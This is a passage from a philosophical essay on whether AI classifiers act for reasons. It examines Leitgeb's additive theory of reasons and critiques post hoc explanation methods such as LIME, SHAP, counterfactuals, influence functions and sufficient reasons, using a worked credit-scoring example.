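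*Weighing Reasons* describes a more careful principle, Restricted Addition, which Tucker defends and thinks survives these cases. Under this principle, reasons add if they don't overlap, if none of them derives from a deeper reason, and if we hold fixed any background facts that change their weight. Some background facts switch a reason on or off, as when coercion may cancel a promise. Others make a reason stronger or weaker. For example, you have a stronger reason to help someone if you are the only person nearby.

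In a deep network, the effect of one input can depend on others. In the earlier example, a recent house move counted against an applicant on its own but in her favour if she had also started a new job. The move can still be a reason if Dancy is right that ordinary reasons also change with context. That someone would enjoy an activity is usually a reason to help them do it, but if what they enjoy is humiliating people, it is a reason not to. Philosophers call the view that a reason's weight or direction can change with its context *holism*, and according to the encyclopedia, it may now have the advantage over its rival, *atomism*. If holism is right, an entry in Lucie's file can be a contributory reason without having a fixed weight across cases, as long as it has a weight in hers.

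### How to give a reason a number

Nair takes a measure of a reason's strength from the theory of evidence. The strength of evidence E for a hypothesis H is

l(H, E) = log [P(E | H) / P(E | not H)]

This is exactly what each entry added to the log-odds in the invented credit model. As in that model, the strengths of independent pieces of evidence add. If two pieces aren't independent, the second needs a different term, which measures what it adds once the first is known:

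l(H, E and E′) = l(H, E) + log [P(E′ | H and E) / P(E′ | not H and E)]

In Nair's example, two men who avoid each other, John and Bill, might come to a party. Hearing that John will come is a reason to believe that exactly one of them will come, and so is hearing that Bill will come. Hearing both is not a reason to believe it. If exactly one of them comes and we know it is John, the probability that Bill comes too is zero, so hearing that Bill will also come removes all the support that hearing about John provided.

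The blog post *Nair on adding up reasons* asks why strength should be measured by this formula when the literature offers many others. Nair doesn't claim it is the only legitimate one, and finds similar results for several others. A few philosophers, including John Hawthorne and Ofra Magidor, are sceptical about weighing reasons at all, partly because they think reasons are too unlike objects on a scale. If they are right, adding up signals is a poor way to describe anyone's reasons, including the historian's, so their objection doesn't show that people have reasons where classifiers lack them.

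### Rain and rivers

A better reply for the sceptic is that signals do have weights, but this does not make them reasons in any interesting sense. Suppose each shower in a wet week raises a river a little, until it floods a town. No single shower is decisive, though a hydrologist could work out how much each one contributed, and even subtract the effect of a dry afternoon. But the river does not take the rain as a point in favour of flooding. The showers explain the flood, so they are explanatory reasons, and the sceptic says that A's signals are no more than that.

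Sandis uses the term *agential reasons* for considerations that an agent takes to favour its course of action. The river has no agential reasons, however its causes combine.

One could answer that A's signals, unlike the showers in the river case, are evidence. Late payments are more common among people who default, so a late payment is a normative reason to expect default, and its weight reflects how good a reason it is. This difference is real, but the sceptic can replace the river with a barometer. Falling air pressure is evidence of a coming storm and moves the needle, and the maker has marked the dial so that the needle's position matches the strength of the evidence. The barometer still doesn't expect a storm, let alone expect one because the pressure has fallen.

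In *Explainable AI Does not Provide Reason Explanations*, Graff (2025) develops this kind of scepticism into a general argument, directed partly at Zerilli. Graff divides accounts of reason explanations into two families. On causal or dispositional accounts, to act for a reason is to be moved by suitable inner states. Graff objects that it is unclear how an opaque model's states could amount to taking something as favouring an output. On interpretative accounts, a reason explanation has to show why the decision seemed good from the decision-maker's own perspective. Whoever gives the explanation must be able to answer further questions about why the decision-maker thought it right, and must assume that the decision-maker has recognisable concerns and beliefs. Graff argues that opaque models and the methods for explaining them fail these conditions too, and that causal explanation suits such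 models better. Graff also argues that talk of reasons may lead users to rely on these systems too much.

Schmidt, Baum and colleagues are more hopeful. They think reason explanations are especially well suited to cases in which a human supervisor disagrees with an AI system's recommendation. They then ask whether and how such explanations could be made to fit AI systems.

The barometer is a counterexample to inferring motivating reasons from addition alone, or from addition plus good evidence. But a sceptic who uses this example can't rely on the argument from silence, because anyone can see how a barometer works and state the single cause of its reading. If it lacks reasons, that has nothing to do with what engineers can or can't say, so the sceptic now needs a theory of what it is to have a reason.

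### Leitgeb's theory of reasons

Hannes Leitgeb, a philosopher and mathematician at LMU Munich, has made the idea of adding reasons precise enough to apply to a network. In *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons*, Hornischer and Leitgeb (2025) use his theory to interpret individual neurons (a network's units) and groups of them.

The theory starts with a finite set of possible situations. For a network that reads handwritten digits, each situation is an image together with its correct label. A proposition, such as "the image shows a 3", is the set of situations in which it is true. A reason is a *vector*, here a list with one number for each situation. Each number measures how strongly the reason supports that situation being the actual one. To combine two reasons, one adds their vectors number by number.

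A reason changes probabilities in a fixed way. If P(w) is the probability of situation w beforehand and r_w is the number that the reason r gives it, the new probability is

P′(w) = P(w) · exp(r_w) / Σ_v P(v) · exp(r_v)

where the sum in the denominator runs over all the situations and makes the new probabilities add up to 1. The strength of r for a proposition A is then half the logarithm of the ratio of the new odds to the old:

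strength = ½ · log { [P′(A) / P′(not A)] / [P(A) / P(not A)] }

The factor of ½ gives a strength of 1 to the simplest kind of reason, which assigns +1 to every situation where A is true and −1 to every other. Such a reason multiplies the odds by exp(2), and half the logarithm of that is 1. In the credit model, a weak signal that adds 0.1 to the log-odds has a strength of 0.05, and the bankruptcy flag has a strength of 1.5.

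Hornischer and Leitgeb get a neuron's vector by running the network on each situation and recording the neuron's activation, which is the number it outputs. An invented example with four equally likely images shows how this works:

| | First 3 | Second 3 | An 8 | A 1 | Strength for "it shows a 3" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron U | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Neuron V | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Neuron W | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
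| U and V together | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1.22 |
| U and W together | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.78 |

For neuron U, the old odds of a 3 are 1, since two of the four images show one. The new odds are [exp(2) + exp(1)] / [exp(1) + exp(0)], or about 2.72, so the neuron's strength for "it shows a 3" is half the logarithm of 2.72, or 0.5. Its strength is −0.15 for "it shows an 8" and −0.73 for "it shows a 1". One neuron can therefore count for some propositions and against others, which is useful because neurons in real networks often respond to more than one thing.

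The last two rows show that adding vectors is not the same as adding strengths. U and W both respond to the 8, so together they are a weaker reason for a 3 than the sum of their strengths would suggest. U and V respond to different wrong images, and together they are a stronger reason than their sum would suggest. The theory can therefore combine reasons by adding vectors and still allow for cases like the cinema and the restaurant, where the strengths of reasons do not simply add up.

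### Testing it on handwritten digits

Hornischer and Leitgeb first tried the method on LeNet, a classic network for reading handwriting, which they trained on the standard MNIST digits. It correctly classified more than 99% of images it had not seen. They computed strengths from 1,024 of these images. For the proposition that the image shows a 3, neurons in the early layers had fairly low strengths, and those in later layers had higher ones, for or against. Each of the ten output neurons counted strongly for its own digit and against the others, as it should.

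If these strengths describe what produces the output, changing the right neurons should change the prediction. Hornischer and Leitgeb tested this on a hidden layer of 128 neurons. For images of a given digit, they replaced the activation a of each of the 20 neurons that counted most strongly against that digit with m − 3a, where m is that neuron's average activation. For every digit except 1, the network then always predicted a different digit.

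In the reverse test, they took images of other digits and changed the 20 neurons that counted most strongly *for* a chosen digit, this time to m − 5a. They counted a success only if the network then predicted the chosen digit. This happened about 60% of the time for most digits and less often for 3, 4 and 9. Elsewhere in the paper, they report rates below 60% for six of the ten digits.

The reverse test is the better evidence, despite its lower success rate. Twenty neurons are nearly a sixth of the layer, so pushing any 20 hard enough might change the prediction. Hornischer and Leitgeb report no comparison with 20 random neurons, which would have settled this. But a random disturbance would rarely produce one particular digit out of ten, so the reverse test's success rate near 60% suggests that the strengths identify neurons that matter for that digit.

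They also trained new networks with an added penalty for weak reasons. One version of the penalty raised success in the reverse test to between 60% and 80% for every digit. It also made the network harder to fool with adversarial noise. At one noise level, its accuracy was 78.6%, compared with 69.9% for a network trained in the usual way. Another version raised success well above 90% for every digit except 2 but gave no such protection, so a network can evidently have clearer measured reasons without being harder to fool.

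A further experiment used Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The model was right about 91% of the time. The researchers then changed ten of the 896 numbers in its last layer, the five that counted most strongly for the answer and the five that counted most strongly against it. This reversed 97.9% of the model's correct "positive" answers and 98.6% of its correct "negative" ones. Large effects from changing the last layer are not very surprising, because it is so close to the output. Hornischer and Leitgeb say that they aimed for breadth over depth and that bigger models and harder tasks should come next.

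### What the strengths measure

The strengths depend on how the neurons' activations are scaled. In networks like LeNet, an engineer can double a hidden neuron's activations and halve its outgoing weights without changing any output. In the table, doubling neuron U's activations raises its strength from 0.5 to 1. Two networks that behave identically on every possible image can therefore have different strengths, and their lists of the 20 strongest neurons may differ.

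The researchers also choose the propositions. The formula gives a neuron a strength for any proposition that is neither certain nor impossible. If most 7s in the sample were written with blue pens, a neuron that responds to 7s will count in favour of "the writer used a blue pen", even if the images are in black and white. Intervening on the neurons helps because it shows which propositions the output depends on. But it cannot show that the network distinguishes between an image being a 7 and an image merely having the features that 7s in the sample share.

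Leitgeb presented the theory as an account of *normative* reasons for belief, not of neural networks. The journal version, *The Additive Logic of Epistemic Reasons*, takes these reasons to be facts and sets out how strongly they ought to move a rational believer. It adds direct reasons only when they don't overlap. A simplified version was forthcoming in June 2026, according to LMU Munich. Leitgeb wrote only that the theory "might have some applications in explainable AI" when announcing a talk on it at the Université Paris 1 Panthéon-Sorbonne's *Séminaire général de l'IHPST*. Applying the theory to LeNet requires treating a neuron's activations as facts and a trained network as a rational believer.

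For Hornischer and Leitgeb, having a reason for a proposition is a *propositional attitude*, a state such as believing or doubting that something is so. But their formula can be applied to anything that gives a number for each of a set of situations, including a barometer, which has no attitudes. If the situations are the days of a year, the activation is the needle's position and the proposition is "a storm follows", a good barometer with a suitable scale will have a high strength. The method can measure how much support a neuron's activity gives to a proposition, and the digit tests are evidence that some of this support affects the output. That is more than the argument from silence allows. Whether the support is also the classifier's own reason depends on whether the classifier has attitudes, which the formula can't show because it gives the same strength either way.

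## What do the standard explanation methods supply?

Leitgeb's theory is recent, and engineers who want to explain one output of an opaque classifier usually rely on a *post hoc explanation*, which they produce afterwards by fitting a simpler model to the classifier or testing it on altered inputs. Some methods give every input a score. Others look for a change that would reverse the output, point to similar past cases, or find a set of inputs that guarantees the output. The usual worry about all of them is *faithfulness*, or how closely an explanation matches what produced the output. Faithfulness is easy to check for the invented credit model because we know exactly how it computed the scores of applicants A and B.

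### A simple model fitted around one case

*Feature attribution* gives each input a number for its contribution to an output. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, one of the best-known methods. LIME is based on the idea that a classifier with very complicated overall behaviour may still behave much like a weighted sum near a single case.

To explain how a classifier sorted a document, LIME makes thousands of copies of it with random words missing, runs the classifier on every copy, and fits a weighted sum to the outputs. Copies that closely resemble the original count for more in the fit. With a photograph, LIME greys out random patches instead of deleting words. The explanation is the simple model g that makes this quantity as small as possible:

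Σ π(z) · [f(z) − g(z′)]² + Ω(g)

Here f(z) is the classifier's output for an altered copy z, and z′ is a list of the pieces that z still contains. The factor π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²) shrinks as the distance D between the copy and the original x grows, and σ controls how quickly. Ω(g) penalizes the complexity of g. In practice, Ribeiro and colleagues capped the number of words or patches in an explanation, usually at ten.

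The credit score is already a sum, so without a cap LIME would recover it exactly. A's explanation would then have 115 entries of 0.1 and 85 of −0.1. A cap of ten would leave out 190 signals as strong as the ten that remain. There are about 2 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose the ten, and the random deletions would determine which ones A sees. Even if all ten counted against her, removing them would only lower her score from 3.0 to 2.0. B's capped explanation would list the bankruptcy flag first, followed by nine arbitrary signals. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty with cases like A's, writing that if hundreds or thousands of features contribute significantly, nobody can reasonably expect a user to understand the prediction, even if the user can inspect every weight.

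LIME does better when few inputs matter. Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words of any product review, so that the researchers would know which words mattered, and LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. But greying out patches can't explain why a classifier labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", because the tone is in every patch. And if the output changes unevenly even close to the original input, no weighted sum will fit it well, though engineers can measure how bad the fit is.

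In the most famous demonstration of LIME, its inventors deliberately trained a bad classifier. They hand-picked 20 training photographs in which every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. They then trained a logistic regression to distinguish the two animals using features from Google's Inception, a pretrained image network. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

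Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they would trust the classifier in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered again. Three independent evaluators judged which students had mentioned snow or the background. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who named snow as a possible feature rose from 12 to 25.

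The experiment had no comparison group that looked at the pictures twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow just because they had a second look. The rise is still large. But the classifier relied on one big, visible feature, so the experiment tests cases like B's and gives no evidence that LIME would help anyone with a case like A's.

The same researchers also found a flaw that nobody had planted. A classifier that separated online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism was right 94% of the time on posts it had not seen. LIME's explanations included words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class. The classifier's accuracy was only 57.3% on ordinary web pages about the two subjects. It rose to 69.0% after the researchers removed many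 such words and retrained the classifier.

### Dividing the score among the inputs

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based their attribution method, SHAP, on a rule from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. The inputs are the players, and the output is what they share. Suppose we uncover an applicant's file one entry at a time. For the entries still covered, we average the output over the values found in some background group of people. Each new entry moves this expected output up or down, and the entry's *Shapley value* is its average effect over every possible order of uncovering the file:

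Φⱼ = Σ_J [ |J|! · (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] · [ v(J ∪ {j}) − v(J) ]

Here d is the number of entries, J runs over every set of entries that leaves out j, and v(J) is the expected output when we know only the entries in J. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the entries in which exactly the entries in J come before j.

SHAP assigns a definite share of the score to each of two interacting features, a division that deletion left open. In an earlier example, a recent house move or a new job on its own added 0.1 to an applicant's score, but the two together subtracted 0.1. If nobody in the background group has either, uncovering the move first adds 0.1, and uncovering it second takes the score from 0.1 to −0.1, a drop of 0.2. The move's share is the average of these effects, −0.05. The new job gets the same share, and the two add up to −0.1.

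Lundberg and Lee proved that only one solution of this additive kind has three desirable properties, which *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) lists as local accuracy, consistency and missingness. Roughly, the shares add up to the difference between the output and the average output, an input that contributes more never gets a smaller share, and an absent input gets nothing. But the figure of −0.05 still comes from a convention for averaging, and no change to the applicant's two entries would alter her score by 0.05.

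Calculating Shapley values exactly requires covering every set of inputs, about 3 × 10⁶⁰ sets for the credit model's 201 entries. The problem is NP-hard in general, so engineers usually approximate. Purely additive models allow a shortcut, because an entry's Shapley value is then its own term minus the average of that term in the background group (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025, *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*). If the signals average zero in the group and nobody in it has been bankrupt, A gets 115 entries of 0.1 against her and 85 of −0.1 in her favour. B gets one entry of 3.0 and 200 small ones that cancel out.

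A different background group changes these numbers without any change to the model or to either woman's file:

| Share of the background group with a bankruptcy | A's entry for the flag | B's entry for the flag |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 3.0 |
| One in ten | −0.3 | 2.7 |
| Everyone | −3.0 | 0 |

Shapley values divide the difference between an applicant's score and the average score of a group among the applicant's features, and somebody has to choose the group. If the bank compares B only with other bankrupt applicants, her bankruptcy gets a Shapley value of zero, even though she would have got the loan without it. The arithmetic is correct whichever group the bank chooses.

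SHAP can also give a score of zero to the only input that matters. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, describe a model with two inputs, each either 0 or 1. If the first is 1, the output is 1 whatever the second is. If the first is 0, the output is −0.5 when the second is 0 and 1.5 when it is 1. Suppose all four combinations are equally common, so the average output is 0.75, and consider the case where both inputs are 1. The first input guarantees the output by itself, and changing the second would make no difference. Uncovering the first input before the second raises the expected output from 0.75 to 1, while uncovering it after the second lowers the expected output from 1.25 to 1. These effects cancel, so SHAP gives the first input 0 and the second 0.25.

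A person who asks what the output depended on would take the first input's SHAP score of zero to mean that the input was irrelevant, which is false. Someone could still defend SHAP by saying that it correctly explains why the output is 0.25 above average. Létoffé and colleagues give further examples in which the output varies smoothly, and they think researchers should reassess the main findings of the many publications that rely on SHAP.

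### What people can infer from an attribution

Data scientists often run several attribution methods on the same output and get conflicting results. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies, and 21 had often run into such conflicts. One recalled that a bankruptcy counted towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another.

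Krishna and colleagues then compared six methods on four datasets. For a network trained on COMPAS records, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods produced negatively correlated rankings for several defendants, so inputs near the top of one list tended to be near the bottom of the other. For a network that sorted news articles by topic, most pairs put fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words in the same positions. On photographs, LIME and a version of SHAP agreed closely about which patches mattered, with a rank correlation of 0.90, but two methods that score single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. When the researchers showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioner either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to choose.

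Some of these conflicts arise because the methods measure different things. The simplest attribution is the *gradient*, the rate at which the output changes as each input changes. In the credit model, the gradient for the bankruptcy flag is 3.0 for both women, so bankruptcy comes top of A's list although she has never been bankrupt. SHAP, with no bankruptcies in the background group, gives A's flag 0. Both numbers are right, because a bankruptcy would add 3.0 to A's score, but not having one adds nothing relative to the background group. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) argues that disagreement is informative only between methods that share a baseline and treat missing inputs the same way, and that the most commonly reported disagreements don't meet this condition. Krishna's figures are therefore weak evidence that any one method is faulty, and better evidence that users don't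 know what each method measures.

Even when people use only one method, they can learn nothing from it. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) studied methods that, like SHAP, are both *complete* and *linear*. A complete method assigns each input a share, and the shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output. A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of separate functions of single inputs, each input's share depends only on its own function.

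Suppose an auditor has only an attribution, and she wants to tell whether a slightly higher income would raise or lower an applicant's score. Call her worst-case chance of being right *specificity* for models in which it would raise the score and *sensitivity* for models in which it would not. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that for sufficiently flexible models, including neural networks of reasonable size,

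specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Tossing a coin gives her 0.5 for each, so in the worst case the attribution is no better than a coin toss. The proof works because SHAP depends on the model's outputs for the whole background group. Someone can leave the model unchanged near the applicant and still give her income any Shapley value by changing the model elsewhere.

Worst cases might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five of tables (including one of credit approvals) and three of images. They used attributions to predict whether raising an input slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to that input at all. SHAP was close to random guessing in almost every test. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tables, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

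The theorem doesn't apply to linear models such as the credit model. For other models, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend running the model on many altered inputs instead. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would be enough to test, with a success rate above 90%, whether a model is sensitive to any of ten inputs, provided there is a known limit on how fast its output can change.

Günther and colleagues reach a broader conclusion in a November 2026 version of their paper. They call an explanation *informative* if it rules out some pattern of outputs on other cases that the output being explained left open. By this standard, SHAP is informative about decision trees of limited depth but not about trees of unlimited depth. It is uninformative even about additive models if each term can be arbitrarily jagged, because someone who learns that an entry's share is 0.1 then knows what the entry contributed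 at its actual value but not what it would contribute at any other. They conjecture that a classifier allows useful explanations of this kind for every case only if it is already simple, and they prove one version of the conjecture for data in tables. A's 200 entries are informative to someone who knows that the credit model adds up fixed weights. A would learn much less from them if the bank had said only that it used a computer.

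Attributions can also change when engineers retrain the model. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, consider inputs that are strongly correlated, such as an applicant's income and her ratio of debt to income. Equally good models may rely mainly on either one. They prove that no ranking of such inputs can reflect the model, stay the same after retraining and also decide between every pair. In their credit example, 20 rounds of training that differ only in their random starting point could put income first about half the time and the debt ratio first the other half. They found unstable rankings in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. Averaging the attributions of at least 25 models reduces the reversals to under 1%, but leaves equally important inputs tied. Thackshanaramana B (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, found across 24 datasets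 that models of different types, such as decision trees and linear models, could make the same predictions and still get substantially different attributions, while models of the same type mostly agreed.

Averaging over many models would give a lender a stable account of which inputs predict default, but it would not explain the particular model used to reject the applicant.

### The smallest change that reverses the decision

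A *counterfactual explanation* describes a nearby case with a different output. If x is the applicant's file, the explanation is the file x + v, where v is the solution to

minimise ‖v‖ subject to class(x + v) ≠ class(x)

and ‖v‖ measures the size of the change. In the credit model, we can simply count the entries that change. Reversing a signal turns 0.1 into −0.1 and so lowers the score by 0.2. A needs 15 signals reversed to get from 3.0 to 0, and B needs only her bankruptcy flag reversed. A counterfactual explanation therefore finds a decisive reason where there is one.

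A can choose from about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ different sets of 15 signals. If the bank sends her one of them, it tells her truthfully how she could have had the loan, but nothing distinguishes those 15 signals from the other 100 against her. Unlike an attribution, none of the sets includes her 85 favourable signals, although each of those moved her score as far as any signal against her.

The result for B also depends on how we measure the size of a change. Reversing 15 of her signals would also get her the loan. If the bank treats a past bankruptcy as impossible to undo, or counts removing it as a bigger change than reversing 15 small signals, the nearest counterfactual for B will look just like A's, and the explanation will omit her decisive reason, the bankruptcy.

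In practice, engineers search for counterfactuals with rules of thumb, which may find a case with a different output that isn't the nearest one. Günther and colleagues call such a case a *weak* counterfactual and prove that it is uninformative about arbitrarily complex models. A *strong* counterfactual, the nearest case with a different output, is more useful because it also guarantees that no smaller change would have reversed the decision.

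### Similar cases from the past

The bank might instead tell A that her file closely resembles those of five past borrowers who defaulted. Citing similar cases is a faithful explanation for the nearest-neighbours method, which gives a new case the most common label among the most similar old ones. However, the credit model and deep networks don't compare new cases with old ones. Past borrowers' records affected the weights during training, but once training was over, the bank could have deleted those records without changing A's score.

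Resemblance still shows A what kind of borrower gets a score like hers, and she may be able to point out that the likeness is superficial. But it does not show which shared features raised her score, or that those five borrowers affected it more than anyone else did.

To find the past cases that did affect an output, engineers can use *influence functions*. These estimate how the output for x would change if one training case z had counted for slightly more:

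influence of z on f(x) ≈ −∇f(x)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

Here ∇L(z) describes how the error on z changes with the model's weights, ∇f(x) describes how the output for x changes with the weights, and H describes how the total error curves around the trained weights.

The most influential cases need not be the ones that look most relevant. Suppose the lender set the credit model's weights by counting 10,000 defaulters, of whom 1,000 had been bankrupt, and 10,000 people who repaid, of whom 50 had been bankrupt. Bankruptcy is then 20 times as common among the defaulters, so the bankruptcy flag's weight is the natural logarithm of 20, or 3.0. Dropping one bankrupt defaulter lowers this weight by about 0.001, while dropping one of the 50 bankrupt borrowers who repaid raises it by about 0.02. The past borrowers with the most influence on B's score are therefore mostly people who had also been bankrupt but repaid,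 and a list of similar borrowers who defaulted would leave them all out. For A, even a defaulter with an identical record would have raised her score by only about 0.02, so no past borrower was decisive in her refusal.

Such estimates are less reliable for deep networks. According to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), influence functions can work on a model trained in the ordinary way, but they are not guaranteed to, because ordinary training optimizes only for good predictions.

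### Inputs that guarantee the output

Formal methods offer the guarantee that the other approaches lack. Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, study classifiers with yes-or-no inputs. They call a set of a case's input values a *sufficient reason* if those values guarantee the decision whatever the other inputs are, and none of them can be dropped without losing that guarantee. In their example, a college admits applicants who pass its entrance exam and have at least one of a high grade average, work experience or an earlier application. Greg passed the exam, has work experience and has applied before, but his grades are low. There are two sufficient reasons for his admission: the exam with the work experience, and the exam with the earlier application.

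Darwiche and Hirth allow the word "because" only when a decision has a single sufficient reason. Susan passed the exam and has high grades, but she has no work experience and is applying for the first time. Her exam and grades together are the only sufficient reason for her admission, so Darwiche and Hirth can say that the classifier admitted her because of them. They do not use the word for the decision on Greg.

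By this rule, no "because" statement holds for A or B. Any 101 of the signals against A guarantee her refusal, so she has about 3.6 × 10¹⁷ sufficient reasons, and no signal belongs to all of them. B has about 4.4 × 10¹⁶, each made up of the bankruptcy flag and 86 signals. Darwiche and Hirth call a fact that belongs to every sufficient reason, as B's bankruptcy does, *necessary*. They prove that changing one necessary fact on its own always reverses the decision, so for yes-or-no inputs a necessary fact is the same as a decisive reason. Their "because" is stricter, since it also requires that no other route leads to the same result.

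*Three Modern Roles for Logic in AI* (2020) points out that a decision may have too many sufficient reasons for anyone to list. The remedy is the *complete reason*, a single statement that is true exactly when at least one sufficient reason holds. Greg's complete reason is that he passed the exam and either had work experience or had applied before. A's is that at least 101 of these 115 signals are present. Together with a list of the 115 signals, that short statement covers all 3.6 × 10¹⁷ sufficient reasons, and it is another counterexample to the argument from silence.

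The same logic can expose a bias that a search for decisive reasons would miss. Darwiche and Hirth describe another college, which admits applicants with good grades if they pass the exam, are male or come from a rich town. Bob is a man from a rich town who has good grades but failed the exam. The college would still admit him if only his sex or only his town were different, so neither protected fact is decisive. But it would reject him if both were different, and each of his two sufficient reasons includes one of them. Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision depends on protected facts in this way exactly when every sufficient reason for it includes at least one.

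Sufficient reasons and counterfactuals are linked, because a counterfactual has to change at least one fact in every sufficient reason for the decision. In an example from *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations* (2022), a college rejects an applicant with a low test score, middling grades, a failed essay and a failed interview. The failed essay and failed interview are enough for the rejection, and so are the failed interview, low score and middling grades. Passing the interview would reverse the decision because the failed interview is in both sets. For A, every sufficient reason leaves out 14 of the adverse signals, so any 15 of them include at least one from every sufficient reason. Her nearest counterfactual therefore has 15 changes.

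Létoffé and colleagues combine these sets with Shapley's rule to repair SHAP. Their version gives a set of inputs the value 1 if it guarantees the output and 0 if it does not, then divides the 1 among the inputs. An input gets zero exactly when it belongs to no sufficient reason. The method doesn't require a background group. Each of A's adverse signals gets 1/115, or about 0.009, and the 85 favourable ones get nothing. B's bankruptcy gets 15/101, or about 0.15, which is 17 times as much as each of her adverse signals, although it has 30 times their weight in the score itself. Létoffé and colleagues also compared the top five inputs under SHAP and their version on 11 datasets, measuring overlap from 0 to 1. The average overlap was 0.84 for a decision tree that classified irises but close to 0 for a network that read handwritten digits.

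The guarantee takes a lot of computation. Darwiche and Hirth first convert the classifier into a logical circuit. They can then find the complete reason in time proportional to the size of the circuit, however many sufficient reasons there are. The credit model is easy to convert because its circuit only keeps a running count of the signals. Researchers have also converted some Bayesian classifiers and kinds of neural network, but the circuit for a large network may be far too big to build.

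For complex models, Létoffé and colleagues check the guarantee only against a sample of cases. This took between 1.5 and 4.5 seconds per explanation on tabular data and 49 seconds on digits, where SHAP took 281. Sampling is faster but weakens the guarantee, because a set of inputs that fixes the output throughout the sample may not fix it in the next case. Günther and colleagues show that even rare exceptions can matter. A rule is informative about arbitrarily deep decision trees if it holds for every case it covers, but not if it holds for only nearly every case.

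### Mathematical dependence

All these methods describe how an output depends on something else. Buijsman, in *Machine Learning models as Mathematics*, argues that this dependence is mathematical rather than causal. A trained model is a function, which mathematicians can define and analyse without mentioning any machine. It is also software, which is not identical to any one run on any one computer. The computer that scored A went through a series of physical causes and effects, but an engineer who wants to know why the score was 3.0 is asking about a function that would give the same result on any working computer. A's 115 adverse signals explain her score much as the length of a square's side explains its area.

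Buijsman keeps the familiar counterfactual test, on which an explanation shows how the output would differ with other inputs, internal settings or training data. Engineers usually find this out by running the program again. His account suits the question of why A's file gets 3.0. It is less suited to the question of why the bank refused her last Tuesday, because the refusal was an event whose history might include a faulty disk or a lost job. A mathematical answer to the first question is compatible with a causal answer to the second.

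Mathematical explanations can also be said to give reasons. Hill and Poggiolesi (2025), in *Explaining with Reasons*, connect Darwiche and Hirth's theory to a tradition, running from Aristotle through Leibniz, Bolzano and Frege, that studies explanations that give the reasons why a conclusion is true. They show that logical tools Poggiolesi developed from that tradition yield reasons, in Darwiche and Hirth's sense, for a classifier's decisions. These are explanatory reasons, like the reasons why a theorem is true, and they don't imply that anything acted on them.

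A clerk could memorise the credit model's weights, read A's file and refuse her on the basis of what is in it. If the clerk gave every possible file the same score as the program, then LIME, SHAP, counterfactual search and Darwiche and Hirth's logic would produce the same explanations for both, because these methods use only inputs and their outputs. Influence functions also use the training data and the weights, but they too trace dependence, in this case on past borrowers. Zerilli reads some explanations of this sort as reports of what a system believed, but that reading needs a theory of belief. The methods can establish that each of A's late payments raised her score by 0.1, but not whether the program or the clerk treated those payments as a reason against her.

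## What can an engineering explanation supply, and what does it leave out?

An engineer could easily tell the credit model from a clerk who has memorised its weights, because she knows how the program was made. From the engineering stance, she can describe what its builders trained it to do, which cases they used, what kind of network they chose, how often it is wrong and what some of its internal parts do. Most of this doesn't include a reason for any single output.

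Suppose the bank replaces the credit model with a deep network trained on records of past loans. These records include only people who got loans. The engineer can tell from the training objective that a high score means a high estimated risk of default rather than, say, a low expected profit. She can also tell from the network's design what could not have affected a score. If the network receives only the yearly total of missed payments, the months in which A missed hers can't have affected A's score.

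Error rates come from a test set, the records that the builders kept out of training. Suppose the engineer finds that only 70% of the test-set borrowers with scores near A's 3.0 defaulted, although that score stands for a 95% chance of default. Their scores should have been about 0.85. The network is overconfident about them, perhaps because it double-counts signals that have a common cause. A could use this finding in a complaint, but it applies to everyone with a score like hers, and the engineer could report it without looking at A's file.

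Which of these facts work as an explanation depends on who is asking. Zednik's *Solving the Black Box Problem* also uses the example of a system that rates loan applicants. A bank teller needs to know that dates of birth are entered with the year first, and the employee who decides on loans needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a fairly high risk. The applicant wants to know what contributed to her result. Zednik argues that knowing the weights isn't necessary to make such a system transparent, and usually isn't enough. Engineers choose the learning procedure and the data, but they mostly don't know why a given weight ended up with its value. Zednik regards this ignorance as useful because it lets the network find solutions that no engineer would have thought of.

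### The Humvee at the bridge

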